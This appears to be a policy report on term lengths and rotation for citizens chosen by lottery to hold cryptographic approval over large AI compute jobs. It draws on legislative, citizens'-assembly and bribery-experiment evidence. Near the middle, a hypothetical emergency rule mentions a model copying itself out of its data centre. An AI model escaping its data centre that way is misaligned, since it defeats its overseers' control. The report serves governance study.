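# Term length and rotation for citizens who hold authority over AI compute

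## What citizen keyholders would control, and why their length of service matters

Several proposals for governing powerful AI systems would require a number of independent parties to approve a very large computing job before it could start. The parties they describe are mostly governments, regulators or auditors. Some of the approvals could instead come from ordinary citizens chosen by lottery (a method known as sortition) to serve for a fixed term. Each would be a keyholder, meaning a person whose approval, given with a cryptographic key or part of one, counts towards authorising a use of computing power. Anyone who sets up such a body has to decide how long each member serves and how quickly new members replace old ones. This is difficult because a longer term gives members more time to learn the work but also gives outsiders more time to get to know them.

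### Why AI compute is a form of power

AI compute is the specialised chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI models. During training, a model learns from a very large body of data, and training the most capable models takes thousands of chips working together. Running a trained model also takes chips, and a developer with more chips can run more copies at once.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) counts compute as one of three technical ingredients of AI, alongside data and algorithms. Compute is the easiest of the three for a government to control. Chips are physical objects, so an owner or a government can keep people away from them, whereas anyone can easily copy data or an algorithm once it has been released or leaked. A large cluster also draws so much electricity that it is hard to hide, engineers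 can count the operations it performs, and a few firms dominate several of the steps in making the chips.

Compute matters a great deal to what a developer can build. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) cites analyses that put the correlation between the compute behind a model and its scores on standard tests above 95%. That figure probably overstates the effect of compute somewhat, because the developers with the most chips may well have the best researchers too. Garrido-Merchán points out in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that only a handful of firms and states have access to clusters big enough for the leading models. Whoever can approve or refuse the use of those clusters has a say in which AI systems get built and who gets to use them.

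Companies now largely decide who can use the most capable AI models. Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, gives the example of Anthropic's decision in April 2026 not to release its most capable model generally and to offer it instead to about 50 vetted partners. Stanger accepts that this may have been the responsible choice but objects that one private firm made it alone. *AI-enabled coups*, from the research group Forethought, addresses the more serious risk that a small group could use AI to seize power. It recommends that developers share capabilities with several independent stakeholders so that no small group has exclusive access to powerful AI.

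Keyholders would face the same limits as any control of compute. Sastry and colleagues note that better algorithms each year reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability, and that some specialised models are dangerous without being large. A panel that approves only very large jobs would therefore have authority over the most advanced systems, but rather little over systems as capable as the most advanced ones of a few years earlier.

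### Multiparty control

Sastry and colleagues proposed spreading control over the "start switch" of a large training run among several parties. Manufacturers would modify AI chips and their software so that processing begins only when every party has cryptographically signed the job. Only the holder of a secret key can produce such a signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The parties, which might be regulators, independent auditors or an international body, would use digital "votes" and "vetoes" to scrutinise the riskiest training runs and the riskiest uses of trained models.

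The proposed precedent is the permissive action link, a lock on a nuclear weapon that several authorised people must open together. The comparison is fair insofar as both arrangements guard against one person's mistake or malice. It fits less well because a nuclear lock does its job by staying shut nearly all the time, which harms nobody. Developers would repeatedly bring requests to a compute panel, most of them presumably harmless, and refusing them all would stop useful work.

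Sastry and colleagues call the idea speculative and think that perhaps only extreme scenarios would justify it. They raise two difficulties that bear directly on citizens. First, a scheme meant to disperse power also gives a great deal of it to each party with a veto. Second, keyholders need to know what a training run involves before they can judge it, but some of the details are commercial secrets, so someone has to choose what the keyholders see. Cryptographic proofs that establish a fact about a run without revealing the rest might ease the second difficulty, though Sastry and colleagues present them as a subject for research.

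Engineers have since worked out how chips might enforce such a rule. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, designed a chip with thousands of small "security blocks", each controlling an operation the chip needs. A block generates a fresh random number, which the chip's owner sends to the authoriser. The authoriser signs the number and returns it as a licence. The block checks the signature and tops up a usage allowance, which falls with every operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the operation stops. Ten thousand blocks would take up about half a per cent of the area of an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. Petrie suggests that a quorum of independent parties guard the signing keys, so that a thief who compromised one party would gain nothing. The paper does not cover how those parties should decide.

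Citizens could not sign such licences one by one. Petrie's calculations are based on a million chips with a thousand blocks each and two licences per block per day, or two billion licences a day. A citizen panel would have to approve a whole job or a period of use, and let software issue the licences under that approval.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a more adaptable arrangement. A tamper-proof enclosure would hold the AI chip and a second processor that checks the chip's activity and can enforce a set of rules. Anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states could be given the power to write those rules, and one possible rule is that a large new training run needs several states' approval. A companion report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), allows changes to the rules only with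 the consent of "a sufficient number of pre-specified stakeholders". That number is the threshold, meaning how many keyholders must approve an action before it goes ahead. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) keeps to the stricter version, in which the chips start working only once all the parties have approved.

### What exists in December 2026

There is no public record of any citizen panel with this kind of authority, and the chip-level lock does not exist. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, graded 20 mechanisms by how close engineers are to deploying them and put multiparty control of training runs in the lowest grade, "speculative". As of April 2026, multiparty control had no prototype, and nobody had worked out how to manage the keys, what should happen when a signatory fails to respond, who would pick the signatories, or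 how much delay the approvals would add.

A cruder version could come sooner. Sastry and colleagues observe that enforcement could happen outside the chip, since many cloud companies already run software that applies rules across a data centre. A company could in principle set that software to wait for a panel's signatures. But whoever administers the software could also switch off the requirement, so the citizens' authority would depend more on law and inspection than on cryptography.

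Public debate is mostly about simpler controls. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that no single button can shut off AI. A company can turn off individual servers, but a strong system runs across many of them. The US Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require a way to verify where advanced chips are, to prevent smuggling to China. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the Act was still one of three chip-security bills competing for a place in the annual defence bill in mid-November. It does not address who approves the chips' use.

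Proposals for international agreements fairly often require approval in advance. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, of which four would require an authority's approval before training and seven would send inspectors to the site. The authority is usually an official one. For example, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, has drafted a treaty against the premature creation of superintelligence, and its *Summary* of the draft has a technical body set computing limits. In an emergency, that body's Director-General could change key limits for up to thirty days before an Executive Council had to approve.

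Those who want citizens involved have mostly asked for deliberation. In *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, Vergne proposes standing assemblies of randomly selected citizens to oversee advanced AI. Vergne argues that random selection "shields against capture", but does not propose giving the members keys. The nearest working example in Stanger's article is from Taiwan, where in 2024 the government recruited 447 citizens through a text-message lottery to discuss how online platforms should deal with deepfake investment scams. Support for compulsory algorithmic transparency fell by 27.5 points after they weighed the trade-offs, and nearly nine in ten backed requiring platforms to detect and label AI-generated content. The government took up their concerns in legislation within months. This is decent evidence that people chosen by lot can understand a technical subject and change their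 minds about it. We can learn little from it about capture, because the citizens held no veto and took part in only one exercise, so nobody had much reason or time to try to influence them.

Evidence on length of service therefore has to come from legislatures, laboratory experiments, the lottery-filled offices of ancient Athens, and the volunteers who hold keys for the internet's naming system. Each resembles a compute panel in some ways but not others. Legislators face real lobbying but usually want to be re-elected. Laboratory subjects face real deception, but the stakes are small and the experiments are short. Athenians took office by lot, but in a city where citizens could know a good deal about one another. The internet's keyholders have actual keys, but they take part in a fixed procedure and do not rule on whether a project is wise.

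### A panel of 24

In the example used throughout this report, a lottery picks 24 citizens, and a large use of AI compute goes ahead only if at least 16 of them approve. Every three months, new members replace an equal number who leave. The term length determines how many people join each quarter, which is six for one-year terms and two for three-year terms.

If 16 of the 24 keyholders must approve an action, nine can block it by refusing, because only 15 are left to approve. This blocking number equals the number of seats minus the threshold, plus one. Raising the threshold by one therefore makes approval harder to force but lowers the blocking number by one, which makes the system easier to paralyse. Five refusals block an action when the threshold is 20, and one is enough if all 24 must sign, as in the version that Sastry and colleagues describe.

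Capture means that a member has come to serve an outside interest, through money, friendship, dependence or the hope of employment. An outsider who captures 16 seats can get any computing job approved, however dangerous, and the obvious candidate is a developer whose training run an honest panel would reject. An outsider with only nine seats can block every job but can't approve one, which might suit a rival company, a hostile government, or a group that wants all AI development to end. The harm from a blockade depends on what needs the panel's signatures. If the panel approves only new training runs, existing services carry on. If it also has to renew licences of the kind in Petrie's design, which might last only days, nine people could shut down running data centres within the week.

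Suppose each member has a one in five chance of having fallen under outside control, independently of the others. The probability that outsiders hold nine or more seats, enough to block a decision, is then about 3.6%, while the probability that they hold 16 or more, enough to pass one, is roughly one in a million. Real capture would not be independent, because one briber may approach a dozen members and members influence each other, so these figures are not a forecast. They do suggest that a panel with this threshold is far more vulnerable to outsiders blocking its decisions than to outsiders taking it over.

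An outsider who wants a request approved does not always need to capture 16 members. If the 16 honest members split evenly, eight captured members are enough. Similarly, if four honest members would have refused a request anyway, an outsider needs only five more refusals to block it. Absences also make blocking easier, because nobody can sign for a member who is ill or has not yet been replaced. With three seats empty, six refusals are enough to stop a job.

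### Bought, won over or deceived

A keyholder could knowingly agree to vote as someone else wishes in return for money or a favour, or to make a threat go away. An outsider needs time to find out who the members are, work out which of them might agree, and approach them without being reported. A long term allows more time for this and also makes a bribe more valuable, since a member with three years left has twelve quarters' votes to sell, compared with one quarter's votes for a member with three months left.

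A member can also be won over gradually, perhaps without ever noticing. The same company representatives explain the same projects month after month. They are friendly and mostly right, and eventually their view of what counts as a reasonable risk begins to feel like common sense. A job in the industry may follow. This kind of influence is harder to police than bribery because no single act would interest a prosecutor.

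A deceived keyholder votes honestly but on false information, for instance after reading a summary that describes a dangerous training run as routine. High thresholds help less against deception than against bribery, because a briber must deal with members one at a time, while a single misleading document can reach all 24 at once. A false alarm might also frighten nine members into refusing something harmless. The risk of deception grows as the panel sees less of the underlying material, so the secrecy that developers will ask for would increase it.

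Longer service gives outsiders more opportunity to bribe members or win them over. It may help members detect deception, because someone who has read forty applications has a better chance of noticing that the next one leaves out something the others contained. But a long-serving member can also grow used to trusting the people who write the summaries.

With three-month terms and quarterly intakes, all 24 members would be replaced at once, and no one on the panel would ever have more than three months' experience. Ten-year terms would produce experts, but would also give industry lobbyists years to build relationships with them. Whether a term in between avoids both problems depends on how quickly citizens learn the work and how quickly outsiders gain influence over them. If learning takes six months and gaining influence takes two years, a wide range of terms would work. If the reverse is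 true, any term would sacrifice competence, independence or both, and other safeguards would have to compensate.

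## How long members need to learn the work

A term is too short if members leave soon after they become able to do the job. A citizen keyholder would have to follow a signing procedure and notice when something is wrong with it, judge whether an applicant has described a computing job accurately, and occasionally make an emergency decision within hours. Suppose members serve part-time for about 30 hours a month, roughly what Canada's citizens' assemblies have asked of their members.

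### Signing

Signing is the easiest part to learn because the steps are the same every time. A member might check that the code identifying a request matches the one on the papers the panel discussed and the one displayed on the signing device, sign in front of a witness, and log the time. Someone with no technical background could learn this in a day or two.

Noticing a departure from the procedure is harder, because an attacker would try to make it look like an ordinary nuisance. Members might be told to use a different device because the usual one is being repaired, or that the code has changed because a lawyer corrected a typing error after the meeting. These things sometimes happen innocently, and a member who has seen only two signings doesn't know how often. Holding up a room full of people over a typing error also takes some nerve. Staff could speed up the learning by running rehearsals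 in which they plant a fault and see who objects. If the panel signs once a month, a member needs half a year to see six real signings but could complete six rehearsals in two weekends.

Nobody has timed how long members take to learn to sign, but a month seems a reasonable guess, with two days of instruction, half a dozen rehearsals and one real signing as an observer. Even if it takes two months, learning to sign will not determine the length of the term.

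### Judging a request

Suppose a company asks for 20,000 chips for 60 days, or 1.2 million chip-days, to adapt an existing model for customer service. To see that this is odd, a member has to know that adapting a model normally takes far less computation than training a new one. It also helps to remember that the last three companies with similar projects asked for a few thousand chip-days each. A teacher can explain the first point in an afternoon, but members learn the second by seeing requests.

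The best evidence on teaching members comes from British Columbia, where in 2004 the provincial government asked 160 citizens, chosen by lottery, whether the province needed a new electoral system. They spent six weekends learning between January and March and about six deliberating in the autumn, with public hearings in between. Ratner, who observed the learning phase, describes it in *British Columbia's Citizens' Assembly*. Each weekend took up a full Saturday and a Sunday morning. Two political scientists gave most of the lectures, which members then discussed in groups of 13 to 15 led by graduate students.

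Most of the 18 members whom Ratner interviewed had known little about electoral systems beforehand, and a lecture on the first Sunday about how to compare the systems daunted some of them. By the third weekend they were working through the details of proportional representation. In the closing sessions the facilitators had them compare the strengths and weaknesses of rival systems on their own. If a weekend came to ten hours, all this took about 60 hours of meetings. French (2012), in *Second Thoughts on the First Citizens Assemblies*, estimates at least 30 hours a month for the Canadian assemblies, apparently including reading, or about 90 hours over the three months.

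Members then understood the subject but weren't quite ready to act on it. As the deadline for an interim report approached, Ratner saw them turn back to the teaching staff for guidance on what to recommend. Many did not want to name a preferred system, partly for the good reason that they wanted to hear from the public first. A compute panel would have less freedom to wait because applicants would be expecting an answer.

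People who start out knowing nothing also depend heavily on whoever teaches them. Fournier and colleagues, whose 2011 book French reviews, found no perceptible bias in how the assemblies' staff presented the options, but thought it "hard to believe that the experts had no influence at all". This is a fairly candid admission, since Kenneth Carty, who co-wrote the book, had led the teaching in British Columbia. But Lang (2007) points out in *But is it For Real?* that the members recommended a single transferable vote, in which voters rank candidates, although several Canadian expert panels had favoured a different system, so by the end of the year they were evidently able to disagree with outside experts.

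A compute panel may learn more slowly than the British Columbia members did. Only about 7.5% of the people who received the first letter in British Columbia expressed interest, and Lang found that those who joined liked learning and tended to finish what they started. Their formal education ranged from six years of schooling to a doctorate, so willingness may matter more than qualifications. A panel that drafts its members, as courts draft jurors, can't count on that willingness. The British Columbia members also had easier material to learn. Electoral systems come in five families, a textbook describes them all, and the lecturers had no obvious reason to mislead anyone. An applicant for compute might well have a reason to mislead the panel, and would keep some of the evidence secret.

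With quarterly intakes, a newcomer to the panel could sit next to somebody who had been doing the job for a year. The 160 members in British Columbia did not have this advantage because they all started on the same day.

Citizens' assemblies on AI have been much shorter. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes one that brought 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland together for four days in November 2025. They spent most of the first day learning, partly from a professor who explained how AI works and how much data, computing power and energy it needs. They then wrote 20 proposals, including a federal AI office and a label for work made by humans. In Snohomish County, Washington, 40 residents took three weekends to agree on 35 recommendations about the county's own use of AI. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* puts their collective work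 at more than 1,000 hours, or about 25 hours each. A German assembly of 80 people had eight days, according to *Citizens' assembly on public services with AI*.

These assemblies show that lay people can reach general views about AI policy within days, but they are weak evidence that lay people can judge individual cases. A proposal for a federal AI office may be sensible even if the people who wrote it have only a vague understanding of how training works, but a keyholder with the same understanding may approve the wrong job. People Powered's *Impacts of Citizens’ Assemblies*, a review of nearly 70 studies, concludes that assemblies reliably increase their members' knowledge and skills. That does not establish whether members would learn enough to catch a misleading application.

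Technical difficulty is less of a worry for a panel of keyholders than for a climate assembly. Grist, writing about climate assemblies, wondered whether converting an entire energy system is too technical for a hundred randomly selected people to grasp in a few months. Keyholders would not have to design anything. They would face much the same narrow question again and again, and people usually get better at that.

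Members therefore seem to need at least three months of part-time study to learn the subject, followed by some time with real requests. If the panel receives four requests a month, a member will have seen 24 by the end of six months and had enough background to follow the last 12 properly. That is probably enough to recognize a normal request. Six months is the best estimate, but anything from four to nine is plausible, depending on how varied the requests are and how much applicants hide.

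### Emergencies

In an emergency, the panel might have to decide overnight whether to halt a running system or release a large amount of compute to the people trying to contain one. The reports would be incomplete, and the experts might disagree. The record of citizens' assemblies provides little evidence about how members would handle such decisions, because assemblies rely on having time to deliberate.

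Many members would face an emergency without having been through one before, even if they served longer terms. Suppose emergencies happen at random, once every two years on average. When one arrived, about a fifth of members on one-year terms would have lived through an earlier one while in office, compared with about half of those on three-year terms. The panel could hold a drill every quarter as a substitute for this experience.

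The panel could also simplify the decision in advance. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that an assembly could meet before any crisis and set limits on what officials may do during one. Keyholders could similarly set rules for themselves. For instance, they might agree to halt any job if two named laboratories report that a model has copied itself out of its data centre. The overnight decision would then mostly involve checking that both reports are genuine, a task similar to checking a code before signing. A member could probably do that after two quarterly drills, or about six months.

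If members have to decide from scratch, a few years in office probably wouldn't make them good at it. It would be safer to let an official act first for a limited period, as MIRI's draft treaty does, and have the panel review the decision afterwards.

### Whether longer terms make people work harder

These estimates assume that members spend the hours needed to learn the work. Members with short terms might not, because they would have little time left to use what they had learned.

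Dal Bó and Rossi (2008), in *Term Length and Political Performance*, found two occasions when a lottery gave Argentine legislators terms of different lengths. When democracy returned in December 1983, voters elected all 254 members of the lower house at once. The constitution required elections for half the seats every two years, so half the members had to serve two years instead of four. The parties' provincial delegations divided their members into two groups, and then a public draw in January 1984 decided which group got the longer term. In 2001 another lottery gave 71 newly elected senators terms of two, four or six years.

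Argentine legislators with longer terms worked harder. *Term Length and the Effort of Politicians in Argentina*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised studies, reports that longer terms raised an overall index of effort by 0.21 standard deviations in the House and 0.46 in the Senate. If effort follows a bell curve, the average legislator with a long term worked harder than about 58% of those with short terms in the House and about 68% in the Senate.

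Longer terms affected some activities much more than others. House members with two-year terms attended 50.8% of committee sessions, and four-year terms raised that by 6.3 percentage points. Four-year terms raised attendance in the chamber by only 2.5 points, from 79.8%, but roughly doubled the number of a member's bills that became law. In the Senate, members with longer terms introduced 49% more bills, but their attendance was hardly any better.

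Dal Bó and Rossi explain this as investment, and the published version of their paper, *Term Length and the Effort of Politicians* (2011), calls it an "investment payback logic". A legislator who stays up late studying a border treaty, or closes a private law firm to free up time, makes the sacrifice immediately and gets the benefit over several years. Argentine bills took an average of 327 days to pass after they were introduced, and only a quarter of the House members in the sample won re-election, so a two-year term often ended before the legislator had seen the benefit.

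Campaigning by legislators with short terms doesn't explain the gap well. If it did, the gap should have widened in the second year and been larger for members from distant provinces, who had to travel further to campaign, but Dal Bó and Rossi found no clear pattern of either kind. Senators with six-year terms also introduced 81% more bills than those with four-year terms during their first two years, when neither group had an election coming up. Disappointment at losing the lottery doesn't explain the results well either, because the gap lasted beyond the first few months. As the investment explanation predicts, term length had less effect on House members in safer positions on their party's list, who could expect to stay on anyway.

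The main statistical weakness is that the House lottery was in effect one coin toss between two ready-made groups, so the result depends on those groups having been alike to begin with. They were similar on every characteristic that Dal Bó and Rossi checked, but they could still have differed in something the study didn't measure, such as ambition.

Titiunik (2016), in *Drawing Your Senator from a Jar*, studied similar lotteries in Arkansas, Illinois and Texas. After these states redraw their district boundaries, all state senate seats come up for election, and a lottery decides which seats carry two-year terms and which carry four-year terms. In Arkansas in 2003, senators with two-year terms introduced about 21 bills each, compared with 31 for those with four-year terms. In the 1993 and 1995 sessions in Texas, senators with two-year terms abstained in 4.5% of votes, compared with 2.4% for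 the others. The 1993 session is particularly convincing because the senators sat for nearly three months before the draw, and the two groups abstained at about the same rate until the draw took place. The gap appeared only afterwards.

In Illinois, term length made no clear difference to abstentions or bills. Titiunik tentatively attributes this to Illinois senators having more time and more help. Most of them are full-time and have larger staffs, and they meet for about 160 days every year, while the Arkansas and Texas senates meet for about 60 days every other year. Titiunik also does not rule out that campaigning took up some of the short-term senators' time, although fundraising differed only near the election, if at all.

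### How much of this applies to citizens

All these studies compared legislators who had served the same amount of time so far. They therefore provide evidence about motivation, but not about how much legislators improve with an extra year of practice.

Results about politicians who want re-election can also apply to citizens who will never face an election, because the investment explanation works at least as well without elections. Term length matters most to people with no prospect of staying on, such as citizens who can't serve twice.

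A bigger difference is how soon hard work is rewarded. A legislator's work may get a law passed or improve the odds of re-election, but both take a long time, while a keyholder who works hard understands the next request better, perhaps within a fortnight. A short term should therefore discourage effort less among keyholders than it did among legislators in Argentina.

Members of British Columbia's citizens' assembly served for less than a year, with no chance of re-election, and were paid 150 Canadian dollars per meeting day. Their attendance in the learning phase was almost perfect, while Argentine deputies missed about half of their committee sessions. But the citizens had volunteered, and the assembly's chair told them they were doing something no democracy had tried before. A panel that had already reviewed hundreds of requests would find it harder to stay that motivated.

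Even if the Argentine effect carried over in full, it would make only a small difference to attendance, which matters most to a panel. At the House's rates of attendance in the chamber, an average of 19.2 out of 24 keyholders would attend with the shorter term and 19.8 with the longer one. The large effects were on the number of bills, but keyholders' work has no equivalent to bills, and more bills do not necessarily mean better laws. None of the lotteries included a term shorter than two years, so any estimate of the effect of one-year or six-month terms is a guess. Overall, this evidence gives a modest reason to avoid very short terms and no strong reason to prefer three years to two.

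### Knowledge that goes out of date

Some of what members learn about AI will be wrong before they leave. In January 2025 Phan and colleagues published *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very hard questions from many academic disciplines, and the best model scored 8% on the full set. In November 2026 Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% with tools. The comparison is slightly unfair because of the tools, but the change is still very large. A keyholder who started a three-year term in January 2025 and still relied on the introductory course would now badly underestimate what an applicant's model could do, with more than a year left to serve.

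Rules of thumb about the size of a job also go out of date, because algorithms keep improving. Suppose the compute needed for a given level of ability halves every year. After three years, a job small enough that members would have approved it with little scrutiny in their first month could produce a model that would originally have taken eight times as much compute.

Other knowledge lasts much longer. The signing steps change only when the panel changes them, and refusing to discuss a pending request over the phone will always be a good habit. Multiplying chips by days will still work for next year's chips. The most valuable lasting knowledge is probably about the applicants. A member who remembers that a company once described a training run as routine and left out half of it will read that company's next summary more carefully. Staff can write some of this down for newcomers, but reading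 a file is less vivid than having been in the room.

Dal Bó and Rossi found a hint that legislators' knowledge also goes out of date. If expertise accumulated, a long term should have mattered less to senators with earlier experience in the legislature. They found no sign of that, and concluded that legislators' investments either lose their value within a few years or concern new issues that keep coming up. But with only 65 senators in the sample, they could easily have missed a real difference.

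Long-serving members can keep their knowledge of AI up to date by retaking the course that new members take, so outdated knowledge is not by itself a reason for short terms. Two days of briefing every quarter would take about 64 of the 360 hours a member gives each year, which is a lot but manageable. Experienced people tend to think they don't need the briefings, so the panel should make attendance a condition of keeping a key.

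### The shortest workable term

Judging requests takes the longest to learn, at about six months, and members can practise signing and take part in drills during the same period. A six-month term would be too short, because members would leave just as they became competent. With one-year terms, the two most recent intakes, 12 of the 24 members, would still be learning at any given time, so the panel could not reach its threshold of 16 votes without at least four of them.

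With 18-month terms, four people join each quarter and eight are still learning, which leaves 16 experienced members. This is the shortest term at which the experienced members could approve a request alone, if all of them were present and agreed. In general, with a two-thirds threshold, the term has to be at least three times as long as the learning period. Nine months of learning would require a term of at least 27 months, and four months would require at least a year.

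Members could serve shorter terms if they learned the work before they could vote, and full-time service would also help. Six months at 30 hours a month is 180 hours, or less than five weeks of full-time work. The panel could fit the lectures and reading into that time, but it can't control how quickly real requests arrive. Practice on old requests, including a few that turned out to be misleading, would partly make up for seeing fewer real ones.

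## How the risk of capture changes with time in office

If members need six months to learn to judge requests, the shortest workable term for the panel of 24 is about 18 months. The longest safe term depends on how quickly outsiders can win members over, which nobody has measured for a body like this. The closest evidence is on how bribery changes when officials keep meeting the same people, and how public contracts change the longer mayors stay in office.

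### Why bribery needs trust

Courts don't enforce bribes, so either the company or the member has to act first and trust the other to keep the bargain. A member who is paid before a vote can still vote against the company, which can't easily go to the police about a bribe it paid. If the company promises to pay after the vote instead, the member risks not being paid.

Repeated dealings make it less risky to start a corrupt exchange. A company that brings a request every few months can start with a small favour, such as a well-paid lecture, and see whether the member becomes more helpful. The member learns whether the company keeps its promises and keeps them secret. If either cheats, the other can end the arrangement, and the cheater loses the larger benefits that would have followed. After a year or two, the member may help the company without being asked.

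Regular rotation should interrupt the process, and in 1998 the German federal government issued a directive to rotate staff in sensitive posts. In *Staff Rotation*, Abbink (1999) explained that this might work because officials who won't meet the same firm again have less reason to return a favour, since they can't expect more bribes from it. Firms can anticipate this, and they find an unfamiliar official harder to predict. But there were reasons to doubt that rotation would work. Bribery has influenced the choice of Olympic host cities, although a city and the committee members who vote on it may deal with each other only once. In laboratory games, strangers often trust each other and repay the trust.

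The effect of rotation on bribery is hard to measure in real offices, because people hide bribes and governments tend to introduce rotation just after a scandal, when officials are already being careful. Abbink therefore tested it in a laboratory.

### Abbink's bribery game

Each pair of players consists of a firm and an official, labelled player 1 and player 2 in the instructions, which did not mention bribery. In every round the firm can offer the official between 1 and 9 talers, the game's currency. Making an offer costs the firm 2 talers, even if the official refuses it. If the official accepts, the firm pays the amount offered and the official receives three times as much.

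The official then chooses between an honest option and a corrupt one. The honest option gives the firm and the official 36 talers each. The corrupt option gives the firm 56 talers and the official 30, and takes 3 talers from each of the 16 other people in the session, or 48 in all.

If an official accepts a bribe of 6 talers and makes the corrupt choice, both players finish the round with 48 talers each, 12 more than they would have received in an honest round. But the official does better by keeping the bribe and choosing the honest option, which leaves the official with 54 talers and the firm with 28. A purely selfish official would always do this, and a firm that expected it would never offer a bribe.

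Every accepted bribe also carried a 0.3% risk of disqualification, in which case both players lost all their earnings from the game. A player who took part in a bribe in all 30 rounds would have had almost a 9% chance of losing those earnings.

Abbink compared fixed pairs with changing ones. In an earlier experiment with Bernd Irlenbusch and Elke Renner, he had kept 18 pairs together for all 30 rounds. In the new experiment, 54 people, mostly students in Bonn, played the same game for 30 rounds, but a computer paired them at random each round and didn't tell them who they were playing with.

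Changing the pairs cut the average offer from 2.93 talers to 1.65. Officials made the harmful choice in 14.3% of rounds, compared with 43.3% when the pairs were fixed. Firms with changing partners offered nothing in two thirds of rounds and almost never offered the 6-taler bribe, which was popular among fixed pairs.

Officials turned down bribes about equally often in both versions, but those who had taken money from a stranger were less likely to do anything in return. Firms with a fixed partner also offered an average of 3.43 talers more after a corrupt choice than after an honest one, compared with 1.20 talers more when the partner changed. This is fairly direct evidence that a continuing relationship sustained the bribery.

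In later experiments, rotation consistently made officials less corrupt, but it did not consistently deter people from offering bribes. Bühren (2020), in *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, found that officials in both countries were less likely to return a favour to a stranger and more likely to pocket the bribe. German firms seem to have expected this, since they offered strangers fewer and smaller bribes. The effect was not statistically significant among Chinese firms.

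*The Effects of Staff-rotation in Public Administration on the Decision to Bribe* (Fišar, Krčál and colleagues, 2019) used a game in which officials who took a bribe were committed to delivering what the firm wanted, so they could not cheat the briber. Rotation did not change the proportion of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer harmful decisions. Firms kept offering bribes even though officials rarely accepted. Fišar and colleagues show that this fits a model in which people usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes.

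A panel should therefore expect companies to keep approaching its members even if rotation is working, so a steady number of reported approaches would not show that rotation had failed.

### Changing pairs is different from shortening terms

Abbink's experiments varied whether officials kept the same partners, but all officials served for 30 rounds. The experiments therefore provide no direct evidence that someone who serves for one year is harder to bribe than someone who serves for three. They support drawing a new sub-panel for each request at least as much as they support short terms.

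The panel of 24 could, for example, draw 12 members by lot for each request and require eight of them to approve it. A member who can't promise to be drawn has less to offer someone trying to buy a vote. If the draw takes place shortly before the meeting, outsiders also have little time to approach the members chosen.

Using a randomly drawn sub-panel of 12 has a more mixed effect on members who are already captured. Nine captured members can block every request before the full panel. They need five seats to block a sub-panel, and a fair draw gives them at least five exactly half the time. However, six captured members, who could never block the full panel by themselves, could block about 8% of requests before a sub-panel.

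Sub-panels also create a new way to get a dangerous request approved. Twelve captured members can't force an approval through the full panel, but they would hold at least eight of a sub-panel's 12 seats in about 11% of draws. A company that could withdraw its request and try again would have an even chance of success within six attempts. Any resubmitted request should therefore go back to the same sub-panel members.

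Real sub-panels would probably reduce bribery less than Abbink's changing pairs did. Abbink's computer drew pairs from groups of three firms and three officials, so a firm had a one in three chance of meeting the same official again in the next round, but could not tell when this happened. AI companies would know who the panel's members were and could befriend all 24. Each member would also decide only two of the four requests a month, and so would learn more slowly unless they read the papers for the other two.

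Evidence from real inspections also favours using experienced inspectors who have never visited the site before. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at nearly 6,000 suppliers. Auditors reported fewer violations when someone on the team had audited the same supplier before, but also when the team had less experience or less training. A panel with very short terms would have plenty of members who were new to each company, but most of them would also be new to the work.

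Familiarity can make people less careful even without corruption. In *A Tale of Repetition*, a study of Florida restaurant inspections, Jin and Lee (2014) found that a new inspector reports 13–18% more violations than an inspector returning for a second visit. They ruled out capture as the explanation and concluded that inspectors probably pay more attention the first time. A keyholder who has approved five requests from the same company might well read the sixth less closely.

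Corrupt people could also rig a lottery held for each request. Customs officers in Madagascar's main port were supposed to receive import declarations at random. According to the World Bank, about 10% of the declarations on which importers owed tax between 2015 and 2017 were assigned in breach of that rule. Those declarations cleared customs faster, and inspectors were less likely to call them fraudulent. *Corruption in Customs* (Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues, 2023) reports that handing the assignments to a third party only led to a new form of manipulation. The panel would need to hold its draws in front of witnesses and use a method that anyone could check afterwards.

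### What happened when Italian mayors stayed longer

*Tenure in Office and Public Procurement*, by Coviello and Gagliarducci, provides the best evidence on tenure itself. It covers 28,058 auctions in which Italian towns bought public works, such as roads and school buildings, between 2000 and 2005. Firms bid by offering a percentage discount on a price that the town's engineer had set. The average auction had 21 bidders and a winning discount of about 13%.

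Comparing new mayors with long-serving ones could mislead, because mayors who stay in office differ from those who don't. Favours to local builders might help a mayor win re-election, or they might lead voters to remove the mayor. Coviello and Gagliarducci dealt with this in two ways.

They first compared towns where the sitting mayor had only just won or only just lost. Luck probably decided these elections, so the towns should be similar apart from how long their mayor had served. One more term in office reduced the number of bidders by 11.5%, or two to three firms in an average auction. The winning discount fell by 5.7%. The largest share of a mayor's auctions that went to a single firm rose by 25.6% relative to an average of about a quarter, an increase of roughly six percentage points.

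Their other comparison used a reform of March 1993, which limited mayors to two terms but did not count terms they had already begun. A mayor who first took office shortly before the reform could therefore stay one term longer than one who arrived shortly after it. The extra term reduced the number of bidders by 16.7% and raised the top firm's share by 36.7%. The two methods rely on different assumptions and different groups of mayors, so the agreement in the direction of their results is reassuring.

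Coviello and Gagliarducci think that mayors and contractors gradually learn to collude, although they have no direct evidence of misconduct. Their other data don't support the alternative explanation that experienced mayors choose contractors who charge more but do better work. Each additional term delayed public works by about a month, and longer-serving mayors also tended to pay more for standard goods and services, whose quality varies much less.

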